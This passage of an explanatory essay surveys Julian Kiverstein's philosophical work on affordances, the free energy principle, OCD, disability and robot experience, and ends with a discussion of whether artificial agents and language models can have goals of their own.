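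They have firmer evidence about how people act together. *Skilled we-intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2021) discusses an experiment in which people took planks off a conveyor belt, touching only the ends. Participants switched from lifting alone to lifting in pairs depending on how long the plank was relative to their arm span. Much of the coordination that philosophers usually attribute to shared plans seems to have come from the plank being "liftable by us". However, the experimenters had told everyone to move planks, so the result doesn't explain how people agree on a task.

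Kiverstein and Rietveld gave their fullest reply about language in 2020. They argued that talking and writing have shaped almost everything in the human environment, so that its affordances are "enlanguaged". In their view, an architect who looks at a door and says "too low" is thinking about the door by speaking. They took from Merleau-Ponty the view that a thought does not exist ready-made in the head before someone expresses it. They suggested that silent thought is imagined speech. When the cook thinks "no fish on Thursday", she imagines saying it aloud, and she can do this because she belongs to a community that makes plans by talking about days and dinners.

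One of their own examples is a problem for this view. They held that before people find the words, their thoughts are little more than inchoate feelings, as when someone struggles to remember an acquaintance's name. Yet that person can often reject the wrong names immediately and may know exactly whom she means, so her thought seems definite already. The appeal to imagined speech has a similar weakness, because an imagined remark is itself absent, and critics will say that imagining it requires a representation.

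People with aphasia who have lost most of their language through brain damage can sometimes still do arithmetic or play chess. Kiverstein and Rietveld could accept this, since they meant their account to cover only thoughts that people express in speech or writing, and they presented it as a call for further research. But then, even if their account fully explained language, it would leave some planning unexplained. The 2020 reply gives a good reason to doubt that language is a separate layer on top of perception and action, but it does not yet show how the cook compares two dinners, neither of which exists, without anything in her that represents them.

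### The free energy principle without the scientist

In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) argued that Friston's free energy principle should be separated from the tradition that compares the brain to a scientist. Many supporters of predictive processing make this comparison. It goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the nineteenth century described perception as unconscious inference. On this view, the senses supply evidence and the brain works out the most probable cause, much as a researcher tests a hypothesis. Friston had connected his principle with this tradition.

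Their case starts from what free energy consists of. In a standard form,

F = D_KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)] − ln p(s)

Here *s* is the organism's sensory state, *x* is the state of affairs that causes it, and *q* is the estimate of *x* that the organism's internal state embodies. The first term measures how far *q* is from the best available estimate. The second term, surprisal, measures how improbable the sensory state is. Because the first term is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal.

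Suppose the terms are 2 and 3, so that free energy is 5. Perception can reduce the total to 3 by improving the estimate, but no further, because only action changes the sensory state. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld gave the example of someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C. A body that adjusted by coming to expect 39.8 °C would not survive for long. The person has to act on the fever, for example by seeing a doctor.

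The comparison with science breaks down here because the purpose of a living thing's prediction is often to make it come true. A researcher who predicted that a room would be at 20 °C, and turned on the heating whenever the thermometer showed otherwise, would be a fraud. On their reading, the organism's model exists to keep it in a workable relationship with its surroundings, and free energy measures how badly attuned the two are. The principle therefore fits well with the tendency towards an optimal grip. They also noted that Friston speaks of inference even in bacteria, a use of the word so broad that it gives little support to Helmholtz's theory of perception.

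The paper makes a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that the free energy principle and Helmholtz's theory are conceptually independent. The argument supports this well, since a principle that applies to bacteria can hardly establish how people see. The stronger claim is that the two are incompatible. A follower of Helmholtz can reply that a person with a fever must act, but may first have to infer that she has one. There are also more than two readings to choose from, since *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, by Bruineberg, distinguished a "cybernetic" reading from the Helmholtzian and enactive ones.

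Some enactivists object to the partnership, arguing that the mathematics assumes a steady state that does not change with time, whereas living things develop and change which states are good for them. For example, a cook who takes up baking at sixty acquires new standards, and it is fair to ask how the equation can account for them.

A related puzzle is why a creature that avoids surprise would ever look for anything new, when it could apparently do best by staying in a dark, quiet room. In "The feeling of grip", Kiverstein, Mark Miller and Rietveld answered that creatures are sensitive to how fast they are reducing their prediction errors, as well as to how many errors remain. It feels good to reduce errors faster than expected and bad to reduce them more slowly. If the cook has made onion soup a hundred times, she has almost no errors left to reduce, and she would make no progress on a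 dish far beyond her ability. She is most attracted to a dish that is slightly too difficult, and trying it prepares her better for new situations.

This is a good account of why people enjoy learning, and it predicts that interest should peak where progress is fastest, which psychologists can test. It is less decisive as a defence of the free energy principle, because a creature that expected to make no progress would be content in the dark room. The explanation therefore depends on an expectation of improvement, which presumably has to come from evolution or experience.

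### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

The psychiatric work in Amsterdam began before Kiverstein joined it. For *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (2013), Sanneke de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues drew on interviews with 14 patients, seven women and seven men aged 25 to 67. All had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region important for motivation. De Haan asked them broad, open questions, chiefly about what the treatment had changed. The team used this approach because the usual rating scales mostly measure symptoms, and some patients whose scores had hardly improved said that their lives had become liveable again.

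Patients described changes well beyond their compulsions. Some felt happier or less anxious within moments of the device being turned on. One stopped looking up to the doctors around the table. Later, patients made plans, answered the phone and accepted invitations. One said, "I am so happy to have ordinary problems now." Others were uneasy at finding themselves acting without thinking, or wondered whether the new spontaneity was really theirs.

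De Haan and colleagues described these changes using three dimensions of the field of affordances. Width is the range of things a person could do, depth is how far into the future those possibilities extend, and height is how strongly each one attracts the person. In the disorder, one thing that must be done *now* blocks out everything else. If the cook had the disorder, checking the gas might matter so much that they hardly noticed the guests or the soup. After successful treatment, the field became wider and deeper, and the strength of each attraction better matched what the patient cared about.

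The interviews are persuasive evidence of what recovery can be like, but much weaker evidence of what caused it, since there was no comparison group and all the patients had also received cognitive behavioural therapy. An earlier trial in Amsterdam had found the stimulation effective in about two-thirds of patients, but it had not tested this explanation of why it worked. The researchers also brought the idea of affordances to the interviews, so the fit between the two does not independently confirm the idea.

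Kiverstein's own contributions came later and include a 2017 commentary on closed-loop stimulation, in which a device monitors brain activity and adjusts its own pulses. The patients' unease suggests that philosophers took an interest because a device that can change someone's mood from one hour to the next may make it harder for her to tell which of her reactions are her own.

In 2019 he, Rietveld, the neuroscientist Heleen Slagter and Denys asked whether the disorder is a pathology of self-confidence. This idea was narrower and more testable than that of De Haan and colleagues, who had left open whether the central change was in mood, agency or the sense of self. Active inference can make the idea precise, because in its models an agent gives more or less weight to its expectation that an action will work. Someone who gives that expectation very little weight might turn off the gas, see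 that it is off, and still not feel that the matter is settled.

But checking can itself damage confidence. De Haan and colleagues cited research in which people without the disorder came to distrust their memories after checking the same thing repeatedly. Low confidence might therefore result from the compulsions, or each might make the other worse. It would help to know whether patients' confidence rises before their compulsions decline, which researchers could measure in the days after switching on a device.

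### Pain and disability

Kiverstein has taken the same approach to pain. With Kirchhoff and the pain scientist Mick Thacker, he argued in 2022 that the system behind the experience of pain includes the immune and hormonal systems as well as the nerves and brain. They wanted to explain how pain can be a sensation in one part of the body and also change a person's whole attitude to her surroundings. They used Markov blankets to connect the scales from cell to person, so the trouble with Markov blankets also affects this proposal.

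In a 2020 paper on disability, Juan Toro, Kiverstein and Rietveld used interviews with people who have cerebral palsy to argue that a disabled body is not necessarily a pathological one. They thought the difference depends on whether a person can adapt to changes in the environment. Someone who has always walked with an unusual gait may adapt very well, while someone with a typical body may lose that ability through illness. The view is attractive, but how well a person adapts also depends on what others have built. The same wheelchair user may cope easily in a city with ramps and be stranded in one without them.

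## What has he said about robots and artificial agents?

Two of Kiverstein's papers are directly about robots and artificial agents, which are a small part of his output. In 2007 he asked whether a robot could have experiences. In 2022 he, Kirchhoff and Tom Froese, an embodied cognition researcher in Okinawa, asked what it would take for an artificial agent to have goals of its own.

### A robot's point of view

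"Could a robot have a subjective point of view?" appeared in an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Kiverstein wanted to answer two kinds of sceptic. One thinks that human neurobiology is special, so only something that shares it could be a subject of experience. The other thinks that a machine could only be a zombie, because there could never be anything it is like to be a machine.

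He answered both with a dynamic sensorimotor account of consciousness, which is related to Noë and O'Regan's theory of seeing. The central idea, as Silverman (2018) puts it, is that conscious experience is something people do, not something that happens in the brain. For example, a robot moving around a table could steer by using regular changes in the table's image, which grows as the robot approaches and slides sideways as it turns. If experience consists in skilled activity of this kind, neurons matter because they make the activity possible, and other materials might do the same. The zombie also becomes harder to describe, because one has to remove the experience while leaving all of the activity in place.

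This works better against the first sceptic than the second. The second sceptic, who believes in zombies, can agree that the robot steers very well and still ask whether it feels anything. Replying that experience is the activity only restates the theory. Experiments are unlikely to help here. *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016) presents a family of robot experiments built on a computational model of such regularities. They may show that a machine can learn and use these regularities, but the second sceptic didn't doubt that.

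Kiverstein soon had reservations about the best-known version of the theory. In 2009 he and Nivedita Gangopadhyay criticised Noë and O'Regan for separating mere sensorimotor behaviour from cognition, a distinction that the philosopher Susan Hurley had rejected. In a 2020 paper on the self, he pointed out that all living things, perhaps even plants, minimise free energy, but not all of them feel alive. So by then he needed more than free energy to explain feeling. The 2022 paper on artificial agents is about goals, not consciousness.

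In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) reported that 67.1% of the 166 consciousness researchers they surveyed thought that machines definitely or probably could have consciousness. This was below the 75% that the team counted as consensus. All 166 had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. The team had received 307 responses, but left out people who had not attended, had already answered or did not study consciousness.

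Almost the same share, 67.5%, thought that a full explanation of function and behaviour would still leave out something about consciousness. At least a third must therefore have said yes to both, so many researchers believe in the explanatory gap without thinking it rules out conscious machines. Only 33.6% found the sensorimotor theory promising, compared with 61.3% for predictive processing, the highest figure among ten theories.

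The respondents were volunteers who made up about 37% of the people at the 2018 conference and 16% at the 2019 conference. They answered before ChatGPT existed. Kiverstein is one of the survey's seven authors, but his role was to critically revise the manuscript, so the figures don't show his own opinion.

### Where goals come from

In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese asked how engineers could build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. Kiverstein wrote the manuscript, and the other two gave feedback and suggested edits.

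Kiverstein and his co-authors treated this as the problem of knowing what is relevant, which has troubled AI researchers for decades. Suppose a robot cook has a detailed internal model of the kitchen, the recipe and the guests. Anything in the model might bear on what it should do next, but it can't search through everything to find what does. They thought that living things mostly avoid this problem by perceiving their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start. A hungry animal sees a berry as something to eat, without first having to identify it and then work out that it matters.

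They also distinguished meaning from information, by which they meant a statistical correlation between two things. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but they mean nothing to the tree. Similarly, they wrote, the information in a computer means something only to the people who use it.

Froese and Tom Ziemke had proposed in 2009 that engineers should aim for two properties of living things, autonomy and adaptivity. A system is autonomous in this sense if its processes keep one another going. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds the chemicals together, and reactions among the chemicals rebuild the membrane. Enactivists call such a network "operationally closed", and they call it "precarious" because each process would run down without the others. Unlike a rock, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, a cell has to keep working to exist, and this is supposed to make some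 things good or bad *for the cell*.

The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo defined adaptivity in terms of a boundary of viability, beyond which a system breaks down. An adaptive system near that boundary can tell whether it is heading towards it, and changes course if it is. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery dies has something like adaptivity. But it lacks autonomy, because running its motor does nothing to rebuild the motor. On this view, the goal of cleaning the floor is therefore the manufacturer's and not the vacuum cleaner's own.

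It has proved hard to build a machine that makes and repairs itself as a cell does, so Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that robots could acquire habits instead. Someone who drinks coffee every morning strengthens the bodily and neural processes that make her reach for the coffee the next day. The habit keeps itself going, and would fade if she stopped. A habit needn't help a person survive, as smoking shows. Kiverstein and colleagues used the term "sensorimotor autonomy" for this kind of stable, self-sustaining organisation. A robot with sensorimotor autonomy could judge situations by whether they helped to sustain its habits, which would give it a point of view even though it had no metabolism.

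The substitution makes the engineering easier but weakens the argument. A shortcut across a lawn also sustains itself, because people walk where the grass is worn and so keep it worn, yet nobody thinks this matters to the path. Kiverstein and his co-authors could answer that a real agent, unlike the path, has a network of habits that support one another. But a smoker's habit matters to someone who is already alive and can do well or badly. It is much less clear that habits could make anything matter to a machine if nothing mattered to it before.

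### Pendulums and bacteria

Kiverstein and his co-authors wanted mathematics that could describe such an agent, and they turned to the free energy principle. The free energy in that principle, also called variational free energy, can be written in a second form, equivalent to the earlier one:

F = Σ q(x) [ln q(x) − ln p(s, x)]

As before, *s* is the sensory state, *x* its outside cause and *q* the system's estimate of *x*. The term p(s, x) is the probability that the system's model gives to *s* and *x* occurring together. This form shows why free energy is a useful stand-in for surprisal. To calculate surprisal directly, the system would have to sum p(s, x) over every possible cause of *s*, but it can calculate free energy using only its own estimate and its model.

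But this description applies to almost anything. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam disturb each other through it until they swing in time. A physicist could describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion and reducing free energy as they synchronise. Kiverstein and his co-authors called this "mere" active inference and accepted that it is only a description, since a pendulum can't do anything to change its situation.

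A living thing can choose between courses of action according to what it expects to follow. They called this "adaptive" active inference, and it depends on another quantity, expected free energy. For a course of action π, and for one future moment, a standard form is:

G(π) = − E[ln p̃(s)] − E[D_KL(q(x | s, π) ‖ q(x | π))]

*E* is the average over the sensory states that the agent expects if it does π. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to the sensory states the agent prefers, so E[ln p̃(s)] measures how well the action is likely to satisfy those preferences, which is its instrumental value. The remaining average measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about *x* to change once it has seen the result, which is the action's epistemic value. Both have minus signs, so the agent makes *G* small by choosing actions that are rewarding or informative. For a longer sequence of actions,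 the total is the sum of *G* over the moments involved.

Their main example was a simulated bacterium, which Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley published in 2020. A real bacterium finds food by "running" in a straight line while conditions improve and "tumbling" to a new direction when they get worse. Suppose the simulated one prefers rising food to falling food by 0.9 to 0.1. It expects running to bring rising food half the time and to teach it nothing, so *G* for running is about 1.20. Tumbling brings rising food only 40% of the time, which on its own would make *G* about 1.42. But if the bacterium expects to learn 0.5 units of information from tumbling, *G* falls to 0.92, and it tumbles. Once it has learned most of what tumbling can teach and expects to gain only 0.1, *G* rises to 1.32, and it runs. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

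Tschantz and his colleagues found that agents that balanced the two kinds of value could learn at least some of this behaviour. Kiverstein and colleagues thought the agent was adaptive because it used changes in free energy as feedback on how well it was doing. "The feeling of grip" similarly explains why learning feels good by the rate at which a person reduces her errors.

The simulation shows flexible behaviour but is a poor example of an agent with its own goals, because the programmers chose its preference for food. They also gave the agent only two actions to choose between, so it never had to work out which of countless possible actions were worth considering. An anonymous reviewer raised this second problem, and Kiverstein and his co-authors conceded that most active inference models had avoided it by fixing the options in advance. They hoped that an agent with a history of habits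 would seldom face such an open choice. In a footnote to *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), they added that agents might explore to solve the ill-defined problems that did arise, but left open whether choosing how to explore would bring the relevance problem back.

The mathematics also has a gap. For the formal basis of the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference, the footnotes cite a 2021 paper by Beren Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley. But that paper showed that expected free energy is not simply free energy projected into the future, and that the more natural way of extending free energy forward in time discourages exploration. So the bacterium's curiosity does not follow merely from the need to keep free energy low, and someone has to choose an equation that rewards it.

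To model autonomy, Kiverstein and his co-authors proposed a network of Markov blankets. Each process in the network would have its own blanket, and the active states of one process would keep the sensory states of another within the range it needs to survive. They offered this only as an informal sketch. The philosopher Kathryn Nave had raised a circularity problem like Facchin's for living things, whose organisation is hard to identify in advance because their material is always changing. Kiverstein and his co-authors replied that their sketch fitted her own description of organisms as unstable structures that stay together through their own activity. It may well fit, but her objection was about what the modeller has to know first, and the reply doesn't resolve it.

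### Caterpillars and coin tosses

In 2022 Di Paolo, Randall Beer and Evan Thompson, one of the founders of the enactive approach, argued that enactivism and the free energy principle are incompatible. They objected to the assumption that a living system keeps returning to the same set of states. Early versions of the principle made a stronger assumption, called ergodicity, that the share of time a system spends in a state matches the probability of finding it there. For example, over many tosses a fair coin lands heads half the time, whatever happened earlier. But when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, the range of things it can do changes, and what it can do next depends on what it has been through. If being adaptive means changing like this, a system that always returns to its old states and forgets its history isn't adaptive.

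Kiverstein and his co-authors agreed that adaptivity depends on history. They thought the free energy principle seemed incompatible with this only because the principle also covers pendulums, whose past makes no difference. An agent that balances exploration against getting what it wants would need metastability, which he and Rietveld had used to explain how skilled people switch tasks. Exploring raises free energy temporarily and lets the agent reorganise itself. They suggested that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who get stuck in cycles of behaviour, show what happens when metastability weakens.

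This answers part of the objection. A metastable system can move between patterns without settling into any of them, but a caterpillar acquires patterns it didn't have. The simulated bacterium switches between running and tumbling, and this switching doesn't add a third behaviour. Kiverstein and his co-authors acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built formal models of adaptive agents with metastable dynamics. When a reviewer said that such models were impossible, they replied that Friston had already produced many active inference models with metastable behaviour. That suggests active inference and metastability are compatible, although a brain model with metastable activity falls short of an agent that develops an identity through its history.

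The other objection came from Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, two of whom had helped to build the simulated bacterium. They examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply, described by linear equations with random noise. For the mathematics to work, a system's inside and outside must be independent given its Markov blanket, and there must be no direct "solenoidal" coupling between them, a kind of circulating influence found in systems away from equilibrium. Systems that meet both conditions interact with their surroundings symmetrically. But enactivists think an agent must affect the terms of the interaction in a way its surroundings don't, as when an animal looks for food before it is hungry. They call this interactional asymmetry.

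Kiverstein and his co-authors replied that a real system can break these conditions for a while and still satisfy them on average over a long time. While the fluctuations build up, the inside and outside temporarily depend on each other, which might allow memory and control. They accused Aguilera's team of taking an idealised model too literally. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein had earlier made the same criticism of Bruineberg and his colleagues.

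The accusation is fair up to a point, but a useful idealisation leaves out things that don't matter to the question. Engineers can ignore friction when calculating the limit on an engine's efficiency, but not when working out why it overheats. If an agent controls its surroundings only while the conditions fail, a model that assumes the conditions hold leaves out what it was meant to explain. The simulated bacterium doesn't support the reply either. Its programmers successfully used a method that makes agents minimise expected free energy. That is evidence for the method, and it would be just as strong if the free energy principle were false of every living cell.

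### Competence and having something at stake

Kiverstein and his co-authors ended by admitting that a model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium has no body, takes in no food and does nothing to keep itself in existence. Froese had made a similar argument with Shigeru Taguchi in 2019. They said that an organism exists because of what it does, whereas a simulated agent only acts *as if* it had norms. They added that meaning could not affect what an agent does in a fully deterministic simulation. The 2022 paper leaves this disagreement open, although Froese was one of its authors.

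They also wrote in 2022 that AI still had not solved the problem of meaning and that sensitivity to context had proved difficult to engineer. The second claim is now out of date. In 2026, AI agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires them to notice which of a hundred error messages matters and which files they can ignore.

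Enactivists use "sense-making" for the way a living being finds its surroundings meaningful, and many of them expected that a system without it would never handle language well. The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a reply to a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Thompson, argues that language models have effectively overcome the problem of common sense in practice. This leaves embodied theories with a dilemma: either language models make sense of things without living bodies, or skill with language doesn't require sense-making. The author accepts the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment is technological. The author thinks the second would undermine the claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

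If a language model can produce language without understanding it, it doesn't obviously follow that people do too. A pocket calculator adds without understanding numbers, and nobody concludes that people do the same. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which a model can reproduce without having a mind. That was Froese's view and not necessarily Kiverstein's. None of the first fifty titles in PhilArchive's list of Kiverstein's work, as of January 2025, is about language models, AI safety or AI governance, and there is no basis here for attributing a view on them to him.

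The 2022 paper treats knowing what is relevant and having needs of one's own as a single problem, and language models cast doubt on that step. An agent repairing a program can pick out what matters to the repair, but it doesn't follow that the repair matters to the agent. If an agent can know what is relevant without having needs of its own, an engineer who only wants a competent machine has much less reason to copy living things. Competence is then also poor evidence that a machine has goals of its own, and Kiverstein and his co-authors set out to explain such goals.

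Enactivists can't deny that a language model's goals are its own just because they come from training and the user's instructions, since a bacterium's tendencies came from evolution and it didn't choose them either. They need to rely on precariousness instead. A bacterium that stops looking for food falls apart, while a language model that fails to repair a program is unchanged and can start again. This difference is real, but it is still an open question why having a goal should depend on being able to die from failing at it.
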